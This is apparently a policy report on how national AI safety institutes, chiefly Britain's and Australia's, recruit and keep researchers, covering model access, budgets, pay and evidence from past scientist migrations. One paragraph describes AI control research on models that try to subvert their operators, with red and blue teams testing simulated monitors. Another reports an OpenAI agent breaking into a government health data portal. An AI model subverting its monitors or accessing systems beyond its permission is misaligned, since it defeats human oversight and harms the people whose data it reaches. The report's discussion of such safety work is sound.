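The institute lists "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" among its job benefits. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

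This access makes the work more useful as well as more interesting. If Davies's team finds a weakness before a model's release, the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. Company researchers can study their own company's models in greater depth, but the institute can compare models from several companies. However, The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their best models.

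In September 2026 the institute began to lose this advantage. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister about the institute's lack of access to an Anthropic model, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports. On 22 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

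Politico reported the reason on 24 September, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

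The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports and may differ from the length of the interruption. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the institute was without that model for longer. The reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require them to.

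There is no public evidence that anyone left the institute or turned down a job there because of the episode. It was probably too short for that, and staff could keep working on models already public. A longer interruption would do more damage to recruitment and retention, especially among people whose main work is testing new models. They might prefer to work for a company, where they could at least rely on access to its own systems.

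Britain could pass a law requiring companies to share models before releasing them there, but that might not be enough to secure the institute's access. Earlier in 2026, according to Stan, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it did so again, an American company could not obey both governments and might delay its British release. The institute's access therefore depends on American policy as well as the companies' goodwill.

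### Why did Geoffrey Irving change his mind about company research?

Irving joined the institute in December 2023, started work in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that when he left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside companies, because they had the best access to advanced models and could run much larger experiments.

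He now calls this "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its behaviour) or complete access to the internal workings of the most advanced models. But researchers there can easily come to believe that the work that suits the company matters most. Irving thinks this tendency, company culture and some groupthink have led companies to pursue a fairly narrow range of safety strategies. If those strategies fail, the solution may have to come from outside the companies.

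The institute's own work gives him some support. When it began to study AI control, which means keeping a model safe even if it tries to subvert its operators, no company had defences for the institute to test, so one team of researchers built simulated defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems. This shows that outsiders can work on a problem before companies have deployed a solution, though it doesn't prove that the institute's research led the companies to act.

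The value of model access therefore depends on the research. A team that tries to break a company's safeguards against biological weapons needs access to them. Researchers who simulate defences can use older or openly available models, and some alignment research is mathematical. If the institute lost access again, it could put more effort into such work and into Inspect, its free software for testing models, which several other national institutes already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise argue that the institute has much to offer beyond testing models before release.

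Defenders of company research could reply that the work Irving concedes to companies may be the most important. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on the largest ones, and only the companies that built those models can fully check. Irving also had reason to argue strongly for independent research, since he was about to found a non-profit to do it and was encouraging readers to apply to the institute. But his account is more persuasive than an ordinary recruitment pitch, because he had worked both inside and outside companies and was admitting that his earlier view was wrong.

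Part of Irving's argument for state institutes would apply equally well to a non-profit such as METR or to a university. He thinks the AI Security Institute's work is sometimes good because it is part of the government, and sometimes simply because it is an independent organisation with talented staff. A researcher who only wants independence can find it elsewhere, as Irving has.

### Did researchers who left companies in autumn 2026 join state institutes?

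Several safety researchers resigned or were dismissed from frontier AI companies in autumn 2026. There is no clear sign that any of them has joined a state institute. Only a few months have passed, so some may still be deciding, and employers do not always announce new recruits.

The institute did attract people from these companies when it began, including Leung from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind. But on 12 October 2026 its job board had only eight listings. At least four only invited expressions of interest, including one for research directors. In the listing for work on future AI agents, the institute said recruiters would get in touch if a suitable post arose. Three of the remaining listings were for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and the leader of a group studying risks from AI agents.

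These listings do not show how many posts were unfilled. A call for expressions of interest may mean that the institute would create a post for the right person, or that it cannot yet fund one. The earlier analysis of vacancies found that the institute advertised about 72 jobs a year on average between March 2023 and March 2026, so the small number of listings in October may mean that its growth had slowed.

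The institute seems to need senior people most. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving asked experienced research directors to "come and do my job". A safety researcher who had just left a company after several years might well qualify. But someone arriving from California would normally have to wait two years for some kinds of security vetting and probably take a large pay cut. The institute might also hesitate to hire someone a company had just dismissed, because it depends on that company's goodwill for access to its models.

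Founding or joining a non-profit is easier for someone who wants to stay in California, because it requires no move or vetting, and donors may pay more than a government can. A state institute is more likely to attract people who want to influence policy or already have a reason to live in its country.

### How long do people stay?

The institute does not publish how many people leave each year or how long they stay. Its growth also makes it hard to tell whether turnover is low. If it had about 30 technical staff in 2024 and over 100 in March 2026, at least 70 of them had joined since 2024. Most had therefore not been there long enough to be counted in a three-year retention rate.

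Three known departures suggest different reasons for leaving:

- Irving announced in 2026 that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit there. He called the institute his favourite job so far and planned to continue advising it.
- Bradley, a doctoral student at Cambridge when he spoke to CEPA, was founding an AI start-up in San Francisco.
- Yarin Gal was a research director. By November 2026 AISI described him as a former one, without giving a reason.

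These people are too few and too prominent to represent the rest of the staff. Junior researchers may stay longer because they still have a lot to learn, or leave sooner because companies offer them their first large salary. Still, Irving's reason fits the GlobSci survey, in which family was the most common reason scientists gave for returning home. Higher pay would probably not have kept him in London. An office near his family might have done more, and the institute announced one in San Francisco in 2024.

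The work can also be distressing. *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* (“Are we creating a monster?”), a Korean article by 이 (2026), cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental strain. Researchers at AI companies described similar anxiety. People who study how AI could cause a catastrophe may need a break from it, whoever employs them.

Some recruits never planned to stay long, and several described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a government "tour of duty". The hiring rules may encourage this, since the Civil Service Commission describes appointments without open competition as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period". In the Swiss study of postdocs, the effect of a grant faded once the money ran out. A researcher who joined quickly through a temporary appointment may likewise leave when it ends unless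 there is a permanent post to apply for.

Short stays are a problem for an employer that needs experienced people. If 100 technical staff stay for an average of two years, the institute has to recruit 50 replacements a year to stay the same size, compared with 25 if they stay for four. With two-year stays, half the staff would have arrived within the past year, and the few senior researchers would spend much of their time training them. The institute would also have to rebuild relationships with companies whenever the staff who managed them left.

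Britain loses less if those who leave stay in the country. A tester who moves from the institute to Anthropic's London office is still one of Britain's AI safety researchers if she continues to work on safety, and she brings an understanding of how government works. The companies' expansion in London therefore makes it harder for the institute to keep its staff, but it may help keep those researchers in Britain.

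Britain loses more when researchers leave for San Francisco. Irving seems to have lived in London already when he joined the institute, so hiring him did not add a safety researcher to Britain, but his move to California removes one. Davies's arrival added one if he would otherwise have taken the job in San Francisco. In that case, the institute's two best-documented moves leave Britain with the same number of safety researchers as before, although the government had two years of Irving's work and still has Davies's.

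## How do the newer national hubs compare?

Of the state institutes compared here, only the UK's is known to have recruited many technical researchers. A year after announcing its institute, the Australian government has confirmed who leads it but not how many people work there. Canada's strength is in its universities. There is little public information about recruitment in Singapore, Japan, South Korea or the EU.

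### Budgets, staff and pay

| Institute | Yearly budget | Staff | Pay for a research scientist | Can it hire foreigners? | Model access | Major AI employers nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60 million (A$115 million) | Over 100 technical | £65,000–145,000 | Yes, for technical posts | Tests before release if companies agree | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Australia | A$7.5 million on average | No published figure | A$122,000–173,000 | Not in the first round | Agreements with companies, legal power planned | CSIRO, universities |
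| Canada | C$10 million | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Mila, Vector Institute, Amii, LawZero |
| Singapore | A$11 million | Not found | Not found | Not found | Government agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic, Nanyang Technological University |
| Japan | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Tests models, terms not found | Sakana AI |
| South Korea | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Naver, Samsung, LG |
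| EU AI Office | Not found | About 50 on governance | Not found | Normally EU citizens only | Can demand it by law | Few in Brussels |

*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives Britain's four-year budget as around A$460 million, about 15 times Australia's. Singapore, with about six million people, spends about A$1.80 per resident, slightly more than Britain and almost seven times as much as Australia. But a researcher choosing an employer will care more about team size than spending per resident, and Singapore's A$11 million a year cannot pay for a team as large as Britain's.

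Canada's C$50 million over five years funds more than a state institute. CIFAR received C$27 million for research by outside academics. If that money came out of the same budget, as seems likely, only C$4.6 million a year is left for the government's own staff, computing and other costs.

At the exchange rate implied by Weatherall's figure, Australian research scientists earn about £64,000 to £90,000. The bottom of that range is close to the UK institute's lowest technical salary, but the top is far below the £145,000 available in London. The Australian institute's head of research and testing, who is paid A$180,000 to A$200,000, would earn slightly less than a researcher in the middle of the UK institute's five pay levels.

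### Australia's first year

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025 and soon began recruiting. In a briefing it has since released, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) asked the minister to respond to its plans by 8 December, and applications for most posts closed on 18 January. In its *AI Safety Research Scientist* advertisement, the Australian AI Safety Institute promised technical assessments and published research. Recruits could live anywhere in the country but had to be citizens. The institute asked even standard-level scientists for at least three years of empirical research and experience of evaluating advanced models. Few people outside the frontier AI companies and a handful of other organisations have that experience.

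Kate Conroy, the first confirmed member of Australia's AI Safety Institute, started as its head in May 2026, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026). She is a philosopher who has worked mainly on the ethics of military and government AI. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* reports that she kept her position at the Royal Australian Air Force.

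The government did not publicly announce Conroy's appointment. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that at a Senate hearing in June, the independent senator David Pocock asked why. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, told the hearing that the institute was still recruiting. An announcement would have been a cheap way to attract applicants, especially Australians abroad who might not have heard of the institute.

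By July, Australia's AI Safety Institute was working with the Gradient Institute, a Sydney non-profit, on the risks of interacting AI agents, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. The AI Safety Institute says it has in-house technical specialists, so it presumably has employees other than Conroy. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public headcount or announcement of who leads its research.

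According to AISI, Britain had recruited more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, 13 months after it announced the taskforce that became the institute. Australia's institute is now about as old as Britain's was then. It seems unlikely to have matched this number, given that it was still recruiting in June and had only a small budget, though it could have done so without publicising it.

A shortage of money probably does not explain all of the slow start. The institute's A$29.9 million includes only A$3.5 million for the financial year that ended in June 2026, which leaves an average of A$8.8 million a year for the next three years. If half of that went on researchers who each cost A$200,000, including pension and overheads, the institute could afford a small but respectable team of 22, provided it could find enough qualified citizens.

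Australia's funding continues after the first four years. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 onwards. This should make it easier to offer permanent posts, which appear to help retain researchers.

### What did potential recruits want?

In late 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that supported creating an institute, surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 67.9% thought strong international connections would attract them or people like them to work there. Respondents also valued a clear mission to deal with catastrophic risks. But 90% considered an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker, and more than half felt the same about a budget below A$10 million a year.

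The Australian institute's budget of A$8.8 million is below the A$10 million that some survey respondents called their minimum. According to Failure First, 77% of respondents recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million, which is not much less than the institute will receive over its first four years combined. People who want a strong institute have a reason to ask for a large budget, and some who gave the A$10 million minimum might still accept a good job there. Even so, the survey suggests that some people see a small budget as a sign that the government is not serious.

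The institute has more to offer in international connections. In May 2026 it agreed with its British counterpart to share information and do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* says the agreement could lead to staff exchanges. A few months in London would give Australian researchers experience that is hard to get at home, though some might then look for permanent jobs in London.

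The institute's mission is broad. Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, told the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July that the defining question was whether humans remain in control of what AI does. Conroy told the same event that the institute would also deal with harms that already affect Australians. This may suit most potential recruits, since 58.2% of those surveyed wanted it to cover both current harms and catastrophic risks, while 30.6% preferred a focus on catastrophic risks. But spreading perhaps 20 researchers across such a broad mission would leave very few on each problem.

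### Where could Australia find more researchers?

Australia has a small AI safety community and many more people who might join it. A team of 100 would be only 0.7% of the people in Australia whom Zeki counts as contributors to AI. But most would need training, and the first advertisements favoured people who already had the right experience.

CSIRO is a research partner of the institute and a possible source of staff. Its acting chief executive, Elanor Huntington, confirmed to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee that it would cut 300 to 350 research roles (*Proof Committee Hansard*, 2026). Some of those affected may be citizens with strong technical skills. If so, the institute could keep them in research at little cost, although Huntington did not tell the committee how many worked on AI. The cuts could also weaken a partner the institute relies on. The government has promised CSIRO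 an additional A$387.4 million over four years, 13 times the institute's budget for a similar period.

Sydney is also attracting some foreign researchers for short visits. The Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* page lists an event on testing advanced AI, held with the Californian non-profit FAR.AI during the week of the NeurIPS conference in Sydney. A conference is a good place to meet possible recruits, but under the first round's rules the institute could not have hired any of the foreigners among them.

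Australia announced plans in November for an AI safety regulator that would give the institute a more important role, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, and the institute would carry out those checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The rules would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), from the American network ABC News.

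If parliament passes the law, the Australian institute could have a stronger right to examine models than the UK institute, which still depends on companies' goodwill. That would make its jobs more attractive. But the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government's plan included the people to do this work. The UK had over 30 researchers before it tested most of its models, while Australia may have to build a team and carry out legally required assessments at the same time.

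### Would A$100 million a year make Australia a world leader?

In April 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, proposed giving the institute up to A$100 million a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she argues that this would make it a world leader alongside Britain's, attract leading researchers and engineers, and help Australia win a share of the growing AI testing business. The sum is 13 times the institute's present average budget and close to what Britain spends.

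More money would let the institute create more posts, but it could struggle to fill them. If it spent half of A$100 million on researchers at A$200,000 each, it could employ 250, equal to 40% of the 620 technical researchers counted across the whole field in September 2025. Even if the field has grown a lot since then, Australia would have to train most of its recruits. The institute could instead employ fewer people and pay each of them more, but the government would have to change its pay scales as well as the budget, as Britain did with its technical allowance.

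Chaney also attributes the UK institute's early access to new models to its funding. Funding helps, because a company gains little from sharing a model with a team too small to test it. But Britain had other advantages, including senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who already knew people at the companies. The commentary site hey.paris adds that Britain has Google DeepMind, whereas Australia does not build frontier systems.

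A large budget does not guarantee access to models either. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models from the UK institute in September 2026 at the White House's request, when its funding was higher than ever. Australia's institute has signed agreements with frontier AI companies on a much smaller budget. These agreements may not include testing before release, but they show that a government can build a relationship with the companies before it spends A$100 million. The planned law might improve access more than the money would.

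The least certain part of the argument is whether leading researchers would move to Australia. The survey suggests that a budget above A$10 million would remove one reason to refuse a job, but there is no evidence that raising it from A$30 million to A$100 million a year would attract more people. Foreigners could not apply unless the citizenship rule changed. For Australians abroad, a suitable job at home probably matters more than the institute's total budget. Australians in the GlobSci survey who had returned home did so mostly for their families or the quality of life, and seldom for research funding.

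Chaney writes that testing and compliance businesses tend to cluster around places with strong institutions. London fits this description, since Apollo Research and other specialists work near the UK institute, but the MATS fellowship and the researchers already in the city also helped to build its cluster. Chaney also mentions an estimate that AI could add A$115 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030. That estimate covers AI as a whole, not the contribution of a larger institute.

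Chaney argues more convincingly that a reputation is easier to build early, because good researchers attract others. But this also means Australia could spend as much as Britain and achieve less, since Britain started more than two years earlier and had less competition from other institutes.

A smaller increase has better support. If the institute received A$25 million a year and spent half of it on researchers, it could employ about 60, twice as many as Britain had in May 2024. Also raising pay for senior staff and opening technical posts to foreigners would soon show whether a lack of money had held recruitment back. If the institute filled those posts with good people, the case for A$100 million would be much stronger.

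### Canada

Canada recruited AI professors for years before it had a state institute. It began appointing its publicly funded AI chairs in 2017, and each of the 143 belongs to one of three research institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto or Amii in Edmonton. The professors work for universities, and the institutes connect them with one another, students and companies. Someone who wants to study AI safety in Canada can therefore choose among many potential supervisors, even if few specialise in it.

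Montreal has the country's clearest concentration of AI safety researchers, at Mila and at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Yet Mila had five renewals and none of the 22 chairs that Davidson lists as new in May 2026. Of those, 20 are at Amii and two are at Vector.

LawZero is small, but it offers a kind of job in Canada that the chairs cannot. It can hire engineers who have published too little to become professors, or new Mila PhDs who want to stay in Montreal. However, its appeal probably depends heavily on Bengio, and a researcher who moves to Montreal to work with him might have little reason to stay if he retired.

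Canada's record suggests that researchers come for the professors more than for the state institute. Most of the country's leading AI groups predate the institute, and its safety grants go mainly to academics who were already in Canada. This fits the GlobSci survey's finding that outstanding colleagues matter to researchers. But nobody seems to have asked safety researchers in Canada why they came, and in the physical sciences, Germany's Humboldt professors did not clearly attract other researchers from abroad.

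Professors may attract students more effectively than any other group. More than 250 graduate students complete their studies at the three institutes each year. If 4% of them went into AI safety, that would be ten people, as many as LawZero employed in 2025. Canada does not have enough specialised employers to hire ten more every year, and it was already losing more AI researchers than it gained. The state institute could hire graduates who would otherwise leave, but only a few, because it has perhaps C$4.6 million a year for all its own costs.

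### Singapore

Singapore's population is too small for it to rely on its own graduates as much as Canada can. Its universities recruit widely from abroad. Its state institute grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which contributed to almost half of Singapore's highly cited safety articles, so the institute has experienced researchers nearby.

A hub with many foreign staff can grow quickly but may have to keep recruiting to stay the same size. Suppose a group has 30 foreign researchers who stay for an average of four years and 20 local researchers who stay for ten. It needs 9.5 replacements a year (30 ÷ 4 + 20 ÷ 10). With 10 foreign researchers and 40 locals, it would need 6.5. The difference would be smaller if Singapore persuaded more of its foreign researchers to settle.

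Zeki's data suggest that Singapore has had difficulty doing so, since it had the highest rate of net loss in 2025 among the eight countries compared earlier. The figures do not separate foreigners from Singaporeans or safety researchers from others, so the people leaving may have little to do with the institute.

Anthropic's new office could help by giving researchers a second employer in Singapore, and the company's agreement with the government may lead to joint work on model evaluation. Singapore has good universities and a modest institute, but without figures on how many safety researchers have moved there or how long they stay, its example does not yet show that a small state can build a safety hub from foreign recruits.

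### Japan, South Korea and the EU

Japan founded one of the first state institutes, but Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* describes it as developing more slowly than Britain's. Foreign recruitment may also be harder there. In the GlobSci survey, very few scientists in Japan had come from abroad, and few Japanese scientists worked overseas, so there are not many to bring home. Japan would probably gain more from persuading local AI researchers to work on safety.

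South Korea has large technology companies and hosted the latest meeting of the international network of institutes, but neither fact shows that it has attracted safety researchers. A Korean engineer who moves from Samsung to the state institute could increase the number of people working on safety, but would not be a recruit from abroad.

The EU AI Office differs from the others because it is part of a regulator. It can require companies to provide access to their models, and its staff can influence how the AI law applies in all 27 member states. EU citizens can move to Brussels to work there without a visa, so it has a much larger pool of candidates than most national institutes. But it usually requires EU citizenship, which excludes most researchers from Britain and the United States. The office has clearly recruited policy specialists, but the size of its governance staff does not show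 how many people it has hired to test models.

### Why has Britain recruited more?

Britain's institute had a large budget, higher pay for specialists, exemptions from normal hiring rules, technical posts open to foreigners, access to unreleased models and a location in a city with many AI employers. It also started in 2023, when few governments were competing for the same specialists. Australia's institute began with almost none of these advantages, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered most.

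Being inside a government department does not seem to be the decisive obstacle to recruitment. Ayres pointed out that the Australian institute sits inside a department, much like its British and Canadian counterparts, and the UK institute recruited its first 30 researchers while it was part of one. The UK institute's freedom to hire and pay people differently from ordinary civil servants probably mattered more. Another country could copy this relatively cheaply if its ministers were willing to make exceptions.

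Successful recruitment may also help a hub win funding. The UK institute's early hires helped it produce work that ministers valued, which may have made its present, larger budget easier to justify. A government that looks only at that budget could mistake a result of successful recruitment for its cause.

Comparing the seven institutes cannot separate these explanations, because the institutes differ in so many ways and staff figures are missing for most of them. Australia could learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, if it opened its next technical posts to foreigners at the same pay and recorded where each qualified applicant lived, it would find out how many people the citizenship rule had been keeping away.

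## Does a hub add safety research to the world or only move it?

A national AI safety hub can add to the world's safety research by creating jobs for newcomers or for people who have no safety employer where they live. If it mainly hires established researchers from California or London, it may add very little. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI safety, so the best evidence comes from earlier migrations of mathematicians and chemists.

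### The fixed-supply objection

Suppose the world has 100 senior safety researchers, and employers pay each of them £150,000 a year, or £15 million in total. Governments that want hubs then add £3 million a year for salaries. If nobody else can do the work, employers will bid against one another until the average salary reaches £180,000. There will still be 100 researchers, so if one country gains ten, others must lose ten.

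Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists responds little to pay. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for employers who receive no public money.

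In AI safety, the objection fits senior researchers, who are scarce, much better than junior ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, confirms this imbalance. The MATS fellowship has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS rejected about 94.5% of its 2,200 applicants in summer 2026. *Industrializing a small field* repeats a claim that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because they lack mentors, but that figure is too high for MATS, since it exceeds the rejection rate for all applicants. Still, even if only a fifth of the applicants were qualified, MATS turned away about 320 qualified people.

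With so many juniors available, a hub can enlarge the field even by hiring someone who already works in it. If a new institute recruits a tester from Apollo Research, Apollo can promote someone to replace the tester and hire a recent fellow for the vacated job, so the field gains one person. It gains a mentor only if the hub lets someone supervise who wasn't already doing so. China's Young Thousand Talents did this by recruiting scientists from other people's laboratories and giving them their own.

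### Do researchers achieve more where they move?

A hub could also add research if people become more productive after moving there. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) followed about 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They adjusted for each medallist's country, year and score to compare people who had shown similar ability as teenagers.

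| Where medallists worked in 2016 | Mathematics output, weighted by citations (home country = 1) | Extra chance of speaking at the field's main congress |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | 1 | – |
| United States | 5.2 | 5.2 percentage points |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 0.7 points, not significant |
| Other countries | 3.2 | 1.0 point, not significant |

The output ratios come from the study's regression coefficients. The coefficient for the United States is 1.653, so migrants there produce e^1.653, or about 5.2, times as much as those at home. The study describes them as about four times as productive, but their additional output alone is 4.2 times the output of those at home.

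These differences probably exaggerate the effect of moving. Medallists determined to become mathematicians may be more likely both to go to America and to publish a lot. Agarwal and his co-authors also could not trace the jobs of 45% of the medallists and assumed that they still lived at home. People who have left mathematics are harder to trace and publish little, so this assumption may make medallists at home look less productive. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), finds that most of the gap is between academics in the United States and academics at home.

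How much a researcher gains by moving depends on where she starts. The IMF (2021) reports that contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than equally talented contestants from high-income countries, and received 56% fewer citations. If the ratios in the table reflected only the effect of place, someone who moved from her home country to Britain would become 2.8 times as productive, while someone who moved from the United States to Britain would lose nearly half her output (1 − 2.8/5.2). The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Kahn and MacGarvie found no such loss among US-trained scientists from rich countries who had to leave, and Moretti's evidence that large clusters make inventors more productive did not hold up when re-examined. Still, a hub is likely to add more by recruiting someone from a country with no safety employers than by recruiting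 someone from Berkeley.

The institution matters too. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (Yan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) covers 236,394 academics at more than 300 American universities. Those who had earned their highest degree abroad made up about 11% of the academics but produced 14–16% of the most-cited 1% of papers. The difference was substantially smaller among academics of the same rank, in the same broad field and at the same university. Much of the foreign-trained academics' success is therefore associated with working at research-intensive universities, and a hub that places its recruits in a weak department may see less of it.

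### Do arrivals bring newcomers in or push others out?

Between 1933 and 1941, German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists, most of them Jewish, under Nazi laws. Twenty-six later worked in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) examined how their arrival affected American inventors, using 166 patent classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had been active. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these classes.

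In those 60 classes, American inventors' patents rose from an average of 149 per class each year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other 106, they rose from 218 to 249. The increase was about 108 patents larger in the émigrés' fields. Adjusting for other influences, such as the age of each technology, reduced the difference to 75, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes. These figures exclude the émigrés' own patents.

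The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and her co-authors therefore made another estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. This gave an increase of 71%. The results are less certain after allowing for each field's earlier trend, so the true effect may be smaller.

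The growth came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields. Most had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, and inventors already in those fields did not become more productive. The effect was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, about 20 years after the first dismissals.

American mathematicians had a very different experience when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran counted 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, where 29,392 American mathematicians were already active. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects during decades of isolation, so the arrivals competed with some Americans much more than with others. The table compares the papers Americans published each year from 1992 to 1999 with the number predicted from their earlier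 records.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans closest to Soviet specialities | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Quarter furthest from them | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | −236 |

American mathematicians whose subjects were most similar to the émigrés' published 21% less than expected. The émigrés' own papers made up for most of the overall American loss, and the remaining difference of 236 papers is not statistically significant. A similar calculation that runs to 2008 gives a gain of 284 papers a year, which is also not statistically significant. There is no clear evidence that the émigrés, though excellent mathematicians, increased the total output of American mathematics.

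The availability of jobs may explain much of the contrast with the chemists. American departments that trained PhD students employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. Some younger mathematicians moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. Chemistry had room for new inventors, many of whom didn't need a university post. The comparison is imperfect because one study counts patents over several decades and the other counts papers over a much shorter period.

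A state institute that creates 20 posts with new money is more like the chemists' case. A university that fills an existing vacancy with a foreign safety professor is more like the mathematicians' case, unless the other candidates would have worked on something other than safety. Computing and model access can also be in short supply. If an AI company has time to support only three outside teams, a new institute may get access by replacing one of them.

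### Researchers who cannot go to the United States

A hub adds almost a whole researcher if it hires someone who could not otherwise have done safety research. Agarwal and colleagues also asked 610 mostly recent Olympiad contestants where they had applied to university. They estimated that 71% of contestants would study in their own country if the United States closed its borders, because most of those now going to America had no offer from another foreign university. The figure is probably too high, since some would have applied elsewhere with enough warning. But the finding helps explain why a fall in moves to America has not produced a rush to Britain or Canada.

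In the survey, money was a greater obstacle than immigration rules. About two-thirds of contestants from developing countries wanted to study in the United States, and a quarter did. Among those who had not applied there, 57% said cost was a very important reason, while only 11–15% of all contestants who had not applied said the same of the immigration climate. Given a choice between a better university without funding and a lower-ranked one with it, contestants from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely than the others to take the funding.

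Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the total scientific output of future contestants would rise by 42% if everyone who wanted to study in America could do so. With corrected productivity ratios, the increase is 44%. The calculation assumes that moving accounts for the whole difference in output between migrants and those who stay home. It also assumes that newcomers displace nobody, which the Soviet case makes doubtful.

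These were teenagers choosing a first degree, and a salaried postdoc has fewer costs to meet. But a full scholarship may help a safety hub attract doctoral students and fellows more than a faster visa would. The hub should also advertise places before candidates find out whether they can go to America, so that those who can't have an alternative.

### Do separate groups try different methods?

A new research group adds little if it repeats an existing group's experiments. Irving thinks frontier AI companies have settled on a fairly narrow range of safety strategies, which gives independent groups an opportunity to try others. The history of weather forecasting suggests that these groups also need the means to pursue their own ideas.

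*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how several countries learned to forecast the weather by computer after the Second World War. In 1950 a team based in Princeton showed that it could work, using a simplified model of the atmosphere. The head of research at Britain's Met Office preferred a more realistic model because the American simplifications suited weather over the US east coast better than Atlantic weather over Britain. But his model needed more computing power, and the Met Office, which had to borrow computers until 1959, made little progress in the three years before then.

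Sweden did better. The government created a professorship for Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading Swedish-American meteorologist, who returned from the United States and invited colleagues from several countries. Sweden also built its own computer, and in 1954 it became the first country to use computer forecasts in real time, about a year before American forecasters began to receive them routinely. Three of the senior people who later started the European forecasting centre had begun their careers on Rossby's project, and only one of the three was Swedish.

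Both countries tried something that the Americans had not, but only Sweden had the computer it needed. An AI safety hub without computing or model access could similarly be unable to test a good idea. Yang looked at only a handful of countries in one field, so we can't tell from this history how often an independent programme succeeds.

### What happens to the countries researchers leave?

Germany's loss of scientists harmed their students more than their colleagues. Moser and her co-authors summarise Waldinger's earlier research on the dismissals, which found worse outcomes for doctoral students. The scientists who remained did not become less productive, but departments that lost scientists made weaker appointments and produced less research for a long time afterwards. A country with only two experienced AI safety supervisors could suffer in the same way if one joined a foreign institute,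 because she might have trained the next supervisor.

Emigrants can also help their home country if they return or keep working with people there. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used publication records to trace 97,308 people who began their research careers in India. Of these, 27.8% moved abroad, and 73% of the movers had no recorded return, so about one in five left and did not come back during the period studied. The share who left for good is probably lower, because some had left only recently.

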